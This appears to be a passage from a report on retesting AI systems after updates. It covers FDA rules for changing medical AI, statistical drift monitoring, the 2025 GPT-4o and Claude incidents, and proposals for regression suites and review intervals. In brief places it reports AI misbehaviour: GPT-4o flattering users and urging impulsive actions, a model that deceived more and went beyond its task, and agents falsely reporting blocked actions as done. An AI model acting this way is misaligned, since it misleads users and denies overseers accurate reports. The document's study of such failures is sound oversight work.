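The example leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 points. The retrained model detects 181 of 200 test emergencies, or 90.5%. The 95% confidence interval starts at about 86%, below the required 87%, so the maker cannot release the update even though its measured sensitivity is slightly higher than the original's. If the model detects 905 of 1,000, the interval starts above 88%, and the maker can release the update without a new submission, provided false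 alarms have fallen significantly. The maker then updates the label, informs users and records the change.

Now suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. It needs a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The FDA draws similar lines for other devices:

| Hypothetical device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
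|---|---|---|
| Software that analyzes skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Using a thermographic camera, or offering a version for patients instead of clinicians |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

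In the last row, the manufacturer made a planned change but could not test it as planned. The FDA calls this a deviation. Selling a device after a deviation generally breaks the law, and the agency can seize the device or seek an injunction.

In the guidance, the agency also asks how the maker will track harm to patients under each version after release, how it will notice worse performance in particular groups of patients, and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools included a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some companies may monitor their devices without saying so.

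### Separate tests for inputs and performance

Dolin and colleagues argue that clinicians usually check deployed models by hand, at irregular intervals, using average accuracy. As a result, they argue, clinicians may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients. They propose formal statistical tests instead, for models that make predictions, such as risk scores, but not for language models or agents.

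Data can change in at least three ways. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change. For example, a hospital might adopt a new blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, whose results are not comparable with those of the old test. In *label shift*, a condition becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In *concept drift*, the same inputs come to predict different outcomes, for example because a new treatment changes which patients recover.

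A test for changed inputs compares data from recent patients with data from patients before release. It needs no diagnoses, so a hospital can run it immediately. But the model may handle the new patients just as well, so an alarm doesn't mean it has become worse. The test can also miss failing predictions if the same symptoms now lead to different outcomes, because the inputs can look unchanged.

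The hospital therefore also tests performance. With M₀ as performance before release, M₁ as current performance and τ as the largest acceptable drop, the test chooses between

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ.

A variant compares current performance with a fixed minimum. Dolin and colleagues recommend the first version for demonstrating that performance has held up, but their formulation cannot demonstrate this. Its starting assumption is that performance is acceptable, so with too little data it will usually raise no alarm. To demonstrate acceptable performance, the hospital has to reverse the hypotheses and start by assuming that the drop is too large, as in the FDA's bedside alarm example.

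The direction of the test matters most when data are scarce. Suppose a model must be at least 85% accurate, and its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. If the hospital accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test on 50 patients has only a 19% chance of detecting that the model falls short. With 500 patients, the chance is about 90%. The reversed test stops the model unless the data show that it meets the requirement. A model that is still 90% accurate has only a 25% chance of passing that test with 50 patients. With few results, the first test usually leaves a bad model running, while the second usually stops a good one. A lab makes the same choice when it decides whether an agent's approval stands or lapses by default.

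A hospital that tests many inputs and groups of patients also has to limit false alarms, as a lab with many control charts does. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. Staff who can tolerate one in ten alarms being false would set the rate at 10%. When there are several real changes, these methods usually detect more of them than a rule that tries to avoid any false alarms.

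An average can hide a decline in one group of patients, so Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across patients has changed. They leave several problems open, including how to find the affected group and how to detect gradual decline with little data.

### When the true outcome arrives late or never

A performance test requires the true outcome for each patient, known in machine learning as a *label*. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 90 days, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on January 1. If the test needs 500 patients and 10 leave the hospital each day, the 500th leaves on day 50, and the hospital has all 500 outcomes on day 140, or May 20. Until then, doctors may be relying on a model that is wrong twice as often as before.

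A hospital can use an earlier result as a substitute, such as readmission within 30 days, an example from Dolin and colleagues. The 500 results would then be ready by March 21, two months sooner. But the substitute helps only while it tracks the real outcome. If a new follow-up program prevents some early readmissions but delays others past day 30, the 30-day results will improve more than the 90-day results. The hospital can also learn more from a limited number of labels by choosing which cases experts label first, such as those where the model is least certain.

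When people act on a model's prediction, they may never see what would have happened otherwise. If a model flags a patient as high-risk and nurses provide extra care, the patient may stay well. The record then looks like a false alarm, although the model may have been right. Retraining on such records could lead the model to rate similar patients as low-risk.

This problem is easier for the refund agent, because an auditor can usually compare a refund with the order and the policy on the same day. The lab has to audit refusals as well as payments, since a refusal may look final in the records even if the customer was owed money and gave up. With a programming agent, though, a faulty change may cause no trouble for months, and the lab may have to rely on substitutes such as automated tests.

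### Errors that look reasonable one at a time

A deployed model can fail without anyone noticing. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant describes a drug manufacturing client that used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations in its factories. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high.

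The developers had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this one was a packaging site. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and gave lower ratings when they were absent. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in the training data.

The consultant names no client and gives no figures, so the case is not evidence of how common such errors are. It also involves a model used outside the conditions it was trained for, rather than one that gradually declined. But comparing the new site's reports with the training data could have revealed the mismatch before anyone knew the correct rating for any deviation. A long run of ratings with none high-risk could have been another clue. If 10% of deviations were normally high-risk, 29 in a row without one would occur less than 5% of the time. Such a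 run would justify a closer look at the reports, but it would not prove the tool wrong, because a packaging site may really have fewer serious deviations.

### Why the European draft excludes generative AI

From July to October 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S consulted on PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, which sets rules for AI in drug manufacturing. For critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that are both static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). It adds that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP is good manufacturing practice). Companies could use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

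The annex is not final. In February 2026, EMA reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the new date, and as of November 4 Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. According to GMP Publishing, many respondents opposed a categorical ban and preferred risk-based rules. EMA said it was still considering the responses when it announced a workshop, held on June 30 and July 1, to collect expert views.

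For the models it permits, which do not change during use, the draft is close to process verification. A company has to describe the full range of inputs in advance, set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, and put the model under change control. It then has to monitor performance regularly and check whether inputs still fall within the approved range, since even a change in the lighting around a camera could matter.

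PIC/S gives no reason for excluding generative AI beyond the two scope rules, and those rules do not fully explain the exclusion. A language model can have frozen weights, and a company could in principle run it so that identical inputs always produced identical outputs. Process verification does not require identical results either, since no two batches of tablets are exactly alike. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that drug makers already validate tests on living cells, which naturally vary. Drug makers need evidence that today's system is close enough to the one they tested.

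Drapeau gives four reasons why that evidence is hard to obtain for a language model. A company that buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it cannot show that its test cases were new to the model. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated text and may not reflect how it reached the answer. A high probability for the next word doesn't mean that the statement is true, so the company cannot use it to decide which cases a person should review. Finally, the supplier may change the model or its instructions without the company being able to tell. This last problem is the most damaging for process verification, because change control cannot respond to a change the company hasn't detected. EMA has not adopted Drapeau's reasons.

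An AI lab is better placed than a drug company on two of these points, because it can search its own training data for test cases and it decides when its model changes. It still faces the problems with explanations and confidence. It also still has to describe all inputs in advance, which nobody can do in useful detail for an agent that accepts free text from anyone.

Drapeau proposes assessing the reviewer and the model together. A reviewer would qualify for one use of one version of one system, and any change would require a reassessment. Drapeau also wants to test whether reviewers catch specific faults, such as an invented reference. The misrated deviations show why this is not enough on its own. The quality team reviewed every rating, but even a well-trained reviewer who sees one case at a time may have no way to notice that a whole site has no high-risk cases, so somebody also has to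 examine the results in bulk.

### How much carries over to an agent

The FDA can approve changes to a device in advance because the device's job is narrow. A planned change must stay within the intended use, which takes one sentence to describe for the feeding tube software. If a lab described an agent's intended use as "office work", almost every change would fall within it. Reviewers would also have no clear population of tasks from which to draw a representative test.

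Unplanned abilities are also harder to contain in an agent. If the feeding tube software learned to recognize collapsed lungs, the maker could leave that function out of the product. If a new model makes an agent better at finding security flaws, any user may be able to use that ability by typing a request. After each model change, the lab has to look for new abilities as well as check the improvements it intended.

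The monitoring methods also need adjusting for agents. A frozen device's performance changes only if its data or surroundings change, so Dolin and colleagues can test the data first and performance afterwards. An agent may perform differently on identical requests because the lab has changed its configuration, so the lab should test performance even when the inputs look stable. Many of an agent's inputs also depend on its own earlier actions. If an update makes the refund agent ask more questions, customers will write longer replies, and a test of all messages will detect a change in inputs. Comparing only each customer's first message largely avoids this, because customers write it before the agent acts.

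Advance approval could still work for a narrow agent. The refund agent's plan might cover changes to the wording of the refund policy, such as extending the return period for holiday purchases. The lab would set aside test conversations that nobody uses to adjust the instructions, require the agent to resolve at least 85% of them correctly, and compare each new version with the one it approved in March. It would decide in advance which results require a return to the old wording. A new tool for issuing credits or a move into business sales would need separate approval.

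A new underlying model fits such a plan poorly. The lab can agree on the tests in advance, but it cannot describe the change as the FDA's approach requires, because it does not yet know what the next model will do differently. An agreed protocol could speed up the review, but it should not replace the decision.

A lab could also apply the European distinction between critical and other uses within one agent. A language model could read the customer's message and fill in a form, and software with fixed rules could decide whether the order qualifies and issue the payment. The lab could then test the payment rules in the conventional way. The payments would still depend on what the model entered in the form, such as whether a parcel arrived damaged, so auditors would have to compare those entries with the customers' messages.

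## Revalidation after a change: two failures in 2025 and the rules proposed since

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that passed their checks and then made widely used models worse. Both companies published accounts of what went wrong. People used these models mainly to chat and write code rather than to issue refunds, but labs rely on the same kinds of tests when they update agents.

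### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

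OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, so nobody had a measurement to weigh against the good results, and the company released the update.

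The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the update had partly trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the same ratings then make the flattery look like an improvement. A lab should judge an update on at least one measure that it didn't use in training.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, and some of them had the flattering version for up to five days.

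A model can't fail on an attribute that has no limit, even if the lab has a principle about that attribute or measures it carefully. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but OpenAI had no test for it and no limit. It did test for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

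Accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the New York Times reported that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management reportedly approved it anyway because users in the A/B test came back more often. If so, a formal sycophancy test might have changed little unless a bad result had automatically stopped the release. On either account, OpenAI had no rule for weighing testers' doubts against good ratings.

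There were also signs outside the tests. In March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). These emails predate the April update, so the version OpenAI used for comparison may already have had some of the same fault. A test that only checked whether the April version was worse than the March one would have missed any fault they shared.

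OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let problems with deception or personality block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to announce even subtle updates. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: the model scored poorly on alignment tests, deceived more than earlier models and was more prone to go beyond its task. So behavior can now block a release at OpenAI, at least when a test measures it. Jackson objects that a private company should not make such a decision.

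### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. All three came from the software and servers that run the models. The models' weights, the numbers they learn in training, did not change.

| Fault | What went wrong | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers to some of the misrouted requests | From August 5; Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on its own platforms by September 16, with Amazon's cloud still to follow |
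| Corrupted output | Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
| Faulty word selection | New code for choosing each next word exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions | The most probable word sometimes dropped out | Late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

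At first, misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message, so the share of requests understates how many people the fault affected.

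The word-selection fault began when Anthropic tried to repair an earlier bug, which occasionally dropped the most probable word. The company had added a workaround for that bug in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding. The second bug was hard to study because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on details such as whether debugging tools were on.

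Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial with a small group before wider release. They missed the faults partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August. On September 12 it announced on its status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

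A benchmark could miss the misrouting because the drop in score may be smaller than the variation due to chance. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests and the model normally passes 90% of them. Chance alone moves that score by about one percentage point (the standard error). If misrouting affects 0.8% of requests and causes half of the affected tests that would have passed to fail, the score falls by only 0.36 points. The lab would need about 62,500 tests for a drop that small to reach three standard errors. If misrouting affected 16% of requests, the score would fall by 7.2 points, and 1,000 tests would be more than enough to detect it if the lab ran them during the hours when misrouting was that frequent.

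It would have been much easier to check which servers handled the requests. If 0.8% of the refund agent's 2,000 daily conversations went to the wrong kind of server, that would be 16 conversations a day, and software could find them in the logs without judging any answers. For this to work, the approved configuration would have to state which servers may handle which requests. Testing each group of servers separately might not have revealed the fault, because a lab would naturally test the long-input servers with long inputs, and the fault affected short ones.

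The faults confirm that an agent's configuration can change while its weights stay the same. They would also have taken an agent outside its approved envelope if degraded answers led to harmful actions often enough. The refund agent is allowed to pay the wrong amount in at most 5 of 1,000 cases. If one misrouted conversation in ten ended in a wrong refund, misrouting 0.8% of conversations would add 0.8 wrong refunds per 1,000, which might still be acceptable. Misrouting 16% would add 16, which is above the limit. Anthropic gives no error rate for the affected requests, so the real effect is unknown.

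Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, and said that it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account about an agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it acts, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged the exchange worthwhile, but users disagreed, and it reversed the change on April 7. In this case the tests detected the loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much users would accept.

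On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept acting with less and less memory of why. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and use by the company's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

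On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

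A drop of three percentage points is hard to detect. If the model normally passes 80% of tests and a new instruction lowers that to 77%, a lab that tests each version on a separate sample needs about 2,900 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of runs needed, but a suite of a few dozen tests would still miss the drop.

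Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API, the service through which developers use its models, was unaffected. That is consistent with better server monitoring since 2025, though the company doesn't credit it. The new faults arose in the software around the model, where Anthropic's tests were weaker. The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

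Both companies also found that changes can do harm in combination. OpenAI's training changes had each looked good, and Anthropic's word limit caused harm together with other prompt edits. A lab therefore has to test the release it will ship as well as each part of it.

### Contracts and regression suites

Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding when a changed system needs retesting. Most of these researchers write for companies that build on somebody else's model, but a lab could apply the same rules to its own agents.

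*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that a company write a *production contract*, a list of behaviors its application requires, each with a measurable threshold. For a programming assistant, the contract might require that over 95% of database code pass its tests, that every structured output have the right format, and that no code contain a security violation. The company then builds a *regression suite*, tests it reruns after every change to check whether anything has broken. The suite groups tests by risk, and a *compatibility gate* blocks an update if any group misses its threshold. The separate groups help catch what earlier researchers called *negative flips*, tasks that an update breaks even as it raises the average score.

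In this small trial, the researchers wrote 25 programming prompts in three groups and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models, for a total of 525 to 875 responses. They generated them all by hand through Claude's website. Database and login code stayed stable, but tasks with structured output changed more from model to model. For example, Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

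Most of these comparisons are between different models, which users can see and choose, so they reveal little about unannounced changes. The closest case was a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced server change, but it also reports that identical prompts passed in some runs and failed in others, which would explain the result just as well. The study could not have observed the 2025 server faults, because it included Opus 4.6, which came out months after Anthropic fixed them on its own service.

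Three to five runs are too few to enforce a strict threshold. A model that gets the format wrong one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and have no method for deciding when a test suite covers enough.

A contract might have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because its tests would have covered only the failures its writers expected. OpenAI could have done better by working from the Model Spec and requiring, for each principle, either a test with a limit or a written reason for having none. The lack of a sycophancy test would then have been visible, and somebody would have had to add one or justify leaving it out. For the server faults, a format test could have caught the stray Thai characters, but only if somebody ran it while the fault was active. A gate that runs only for announced updates would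 not have been triggered.

### Counting changed outcomes

A lab can also compare two versions without deciding in advance which answers are right. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic as the share of requests whose type of outcome changes from one version to the next:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining, escalating or authorizing an action. The lab estimates D by running both versions on the same saved requests.

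Suppose the old refund agent pays 600 of 1,000 saved requests, refuses 320 and escalates 80. The new version pays 25 customers whom the old one refused, and refuses 25 whom the old one paid. All three totals are unchanged, so a chart of daily rates would show no change, but D is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. Computing D also identifies the 50 conversations that people should read.

Some of those changes would happen even if the agent stayed the same. If the lab runs the old version twice and the results differ on 3% of requests, only the rise from 3% to 5% suggests a real difference. D also counts a harmless change, such as escalating a case that the agent used to refuse, the same as paying somebody who is owed nothing. Abbas and colleagues treat a nonzero value as a reason to inspect those requests rather than a failure in itself. Their paper is conceptual and includes no data.

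For GPT-4o, the statistic would have been close to zero, because flattering and frank answers have the same outcome type. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend scoring the content as well. Stray Thai characters would also leave the outcome type unchanged. D should work better for agents than for chatbots, since an agent that becomes too eager to please will probably start approving requests it used to refuse. The review takes little time because people read only the cases that changed. At five minutes each, 50 conversations take about four hours.

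### Testing every day

Some changes reach users without an announcement that could trigger a test. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) therefore reruns an agent's full test suite every day. The system writes simulated conversations from a company's requirements, runs them against the agent with invented tool responses, and has a model judge the results. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system drafts a fix to the agent's instructions for a person to review.

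The paper reports a 21-day trial of the system on 35 customer-service agents, with an average of 52 tests per agent. Of the 735 daily runs, 728 found no failures. The other seven, across four agents, found what the paper counts as drift, and the system repaired each case within a day.

The evidence that these seven were real changes is thin. The 735 runs contained about 38,000 simulated conversations, so random failures in about one of every 5,500 conversations could have produced seven bad runs. Rewriting the instructions after a chance failure is the same mistake as adjusting a tablet press after every batch. It would be better to rerun the failed test twenty times first. The paper also has no independent record of changes, so it cannot show how many the system missed. Both authors work for Yellow.ai, which sells the platform. GPT-4.1 both played the agents and judged them.

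OpenAI's own tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because none of them measured it, and a daily suite would have missed it for the same reason. If the suite had included a sycophancy test, it might have detected the problem on the first day of the rollout instead of the fourth.

A daily suite of 52 conversations would have had only a modest chance of catching the early misrouting. Counting each conversation as one request, a lab would have sent about 1,250 requests in the 24 days before misrouting increased on August 29. At a rate of 0.8%, around ten of them would have been misrouted, and some of those would still have passed. Detection would have been more likely after August 29, though a suite run at the same low-traffic hour every day could miss the peaks in misrouting. The continuous tests that Anthropic promised would avoid that problem.

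*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends daily tests as well as tests after particular events. A new model version requires all tests on every prompt. An edited prompt requires tests of that prompt and any others that depend on it. After an incident, staff work out which test should have caught the problem and add the case to the suite. The paper reports no experiment.

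Badagi and colleagues propose a daily rule that flags any prompt whose score has fallen by more than 5% over seven days. The rule would not have flagged the 3% loss in Claude Code, even on the test that revealed it. They also advise changing the model and the prompt separately, so that staff can tell which one caused a problem. Anthropic introduced its word limit on the same day it released Opus 4.7, which made their effects harder to separate.

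### Suspension until revalidation

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for financial firms, is the strictest of these proposals. It takes an agent out of service whenever its underlying model changes, until the agent passes its approval tests again. Software checks the model's version with the provider every hour, day or week, depending on the agent's risk. The two higher risk tiers allow no waiver. For the highest tier, the firm must collect at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning, and people must review at least 10% of them.

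The framework treats the agent's instructions similarly. Software computes their *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compares it with the hash of the approved text. A mismatch suspends the agent until somebody reviews the change.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested other parts of the framework in a simulation of 17 agents. When one agent failed its test, the system blocked exactly the six that depended on it. A monitor for shifts in reasoning flagged all seven agents whose data the researchers had altered and none of the other ten. But the simulation used artificial vectors and no language model, and the alteration was large. It also did not include a model change, so the suspension rule remains untested.

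The rule would not have prevented GPT-4o's failure. OpenAI already required the update to pass tests before release, and it passed. A company using the model would have needed OpenAI to disclose the new version, but OpenAI had not proactively announced it because it expected the effects to be subtle. The rule would also have missed Anthropic's server faults, because the models kept the same names and versions. A hash would have detected the new word limit in Claude Code, but Anthropic already knew about that change and had tested it for weeks.

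Suspending an agent also leaves its users without it. If the old version is still available, a lab can usually avoid this by keeping that version in service while it tests the new one. Suspension makes sense when the old version is no longer available, or when the lab discovers a change that has already taken effect. During such a suspension, the refund agent could still prepare refunds for employees to approve.

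### Which changes need which tests

None of the proposals covers every kind of change in these incidents. For the refund agent, a lab could set its revalidation triggers like this:

| Trigger | Retesting | Authority in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All approval tests, staged rare cases, a search for new abilities, and planted violations to recheck the grader | The old model keeps the job |
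| Instructions | The full automated suite on every model in use, with and without the new lines | The old wording stays |
| Tools | New tests for tasks the tool makes possible, and old tests where the agent might now use it | The tool stays off |
| Permissions | If wider, fresh evidence at the new limit; if narrower, a short test of what the agent tells customers when software blocks an action | The narrower of the two limits applies |
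| Serving software | A fixed set of cases on old and new software, and a log check that requests reach the intended servers | The new software handles a small share of traffic |
| User population | Human grading of a fresh sample of conversations with the new users | An employee approves refunds for the new users |
| Incident | The failed case, similar cases in other tasks, and a review of why existing tests missed it | Employees take over the affected task |
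| New outside evidence | A search of the logs for the reported behavior, and a new test if none exists | Unchanged, unless the reported harm is severe |

The lab would record each trigger and why it chose the tests it did, as change control requires in drug manufacturing. If one release includes several changes, the most thorough tests required for any of them should cover the whole release.

Changes to instructions get more testing here than their size suggests. Anthropic's word limit would have seemed to fit AWS's lowest tier, which requires only automated checks. Such checks are enough if the test suite is broad, but the tests Anthropic ran before release were too narrow to detect the harm.

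An agent needs retesting when the lab changes its permissions, even if the change only narrows them. Sadon and colleagues found that agents often reported blocked actions as done, so a lower refund cap could reduce wrong payments but lead the agent to tell more customers that it had issued refunds when it hadn't.

Outside evidence is the hardest trigger to define, because companies receive odd messages all the time. The March emails to OpenAI's leaders look significant now that people know what followed. A workable rule might require someone to search the logs and record what they found after a set number of reports, such as five independent reports of the same unfamiliar behavior within a month. Such a rule could have started Anthropic's August 2025 investigation a few weeks sooner. Some labs' safety policies also provide for off-cycle risk analyses.

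### The cost at the current pace of release

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. The software around a model can change much faster. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on April 10, 2026 to version 2.1.116 on April 20.

The labs don't publish what retesting costs them, so this estimate uses invented working times. In this example, full approval of the refund agent requires people to grade 3,000 conversations at five minutes each, or 250 hours. If the lab released updates at Claude Code's pace, about 45 a month, fully approving each one would take 11,250 hours a month, the work of about 70 full-time graders. If instead one release a month had a new model and needed full approval, and the other 44 each needed an automated test suite and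 an hour of human checking, the total would be 294 hours a month, the work of about two graders.

The delay is a bigger obstacle than the wages. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean audits, or 15 days at 200 a day. The lab would release about 22 more versions in that time, so no single version would complete its audit. The lab could pool audits across versions, but only if its tests give good reason to think those versions behave alike. Otherwise it has to release less often, or keep the parts that affect refunds fixed for a month while the rest of the software changes.

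Gradual release reduces the harm from a bad version but is slow to reveal rare failures. A new version that handles 5% of the refund agent's traffic gets 100 conversations a day. An update that raised unauthorized refunds to 1% of conversations would cause about one a day, and reviewers reading all 100 would notice within days. An update that doubled the rate from 0.05% to 0.1% would cause about one every ten days. A week's trial would give the lab almost no evidence of that increase, so the lab would have to replay saved conversations or stage risky ones before release.

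With 45 releases a month, the lab also needs to compare new releases with the originally approved version, as the FDA recommends for AI devices. Running the suite on that version as well roughly doubles the machine time but adds little human work, because people need to read only the cases where the two versions differ.

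## Re-evaluation intervals at the frontier labs

Some AI labs already have rules for when to re-examine their models, though the rules concern catastrophes such as biological attacks rather than routine errors such as wrong refunds. Anthropic's rules have the longest public history. Since 2023, the company has changed how often it reviews its models, what a review covers and what happens if the safeguards fall short, and it has published its reasons for the changes.

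### From three months to six

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities whenever *effective compute* had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the training methods, so three times the power and three times the efficiency count as ninefold growth. The growth rule was meant for bigger models, and the three-month limit for models that improve after their main training, for example through fine-tuning.

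The policy also called for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed its tests and the capability level that would require stronger safeguards. If Anthropic tested again after fourfold growth, it would catch a model before the buffer ran out. A good way to set a review interval for any changing system is to estimate how far it is from its limit and how fast it could get there, and to review it again before it could. But Anthropic had difficulty measuring the distance. In a review of the policy's first year, it reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its methods.

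Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason in writing first. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said the extra days had produced better evaluations. In October 2024 it kept the growth rule but extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

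That is a fair reason, because a rushed test that misses some of what a model can do gives false reassurance. But doubling the interval is a large remedy for a three-day delay. The explanation also suggests that the teams were short of time or people, which more staff would also have solved. Anthropic could have kept a light test every three months and added a thorough one every six. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar mix of tests that can keep pace with frequent releases and "periodic deeper dives" to check those tests.

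Whether six months is short enough depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with ninefold growth in effective compute per year. At that rate, effective compute triples in six months, well within a sixfold buffer. If progress doubled, which in Anthropic's illustration means 81-fold growth per year, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months and exceed the buffer. The fourfold rule, which the current policy does not include, would have required a new test in under four months at that rate.

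### The move to Risk Reports

By early 2026, Anthropic's test results were less conclusive. On February 10, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI's ability to do AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models over the threshold.

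Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which it said was intended to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The main addition is the *Risk Report*, which the company must publish every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. The report covers all the models on offer, including older ones. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the current policy.

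### How a Risk Report works

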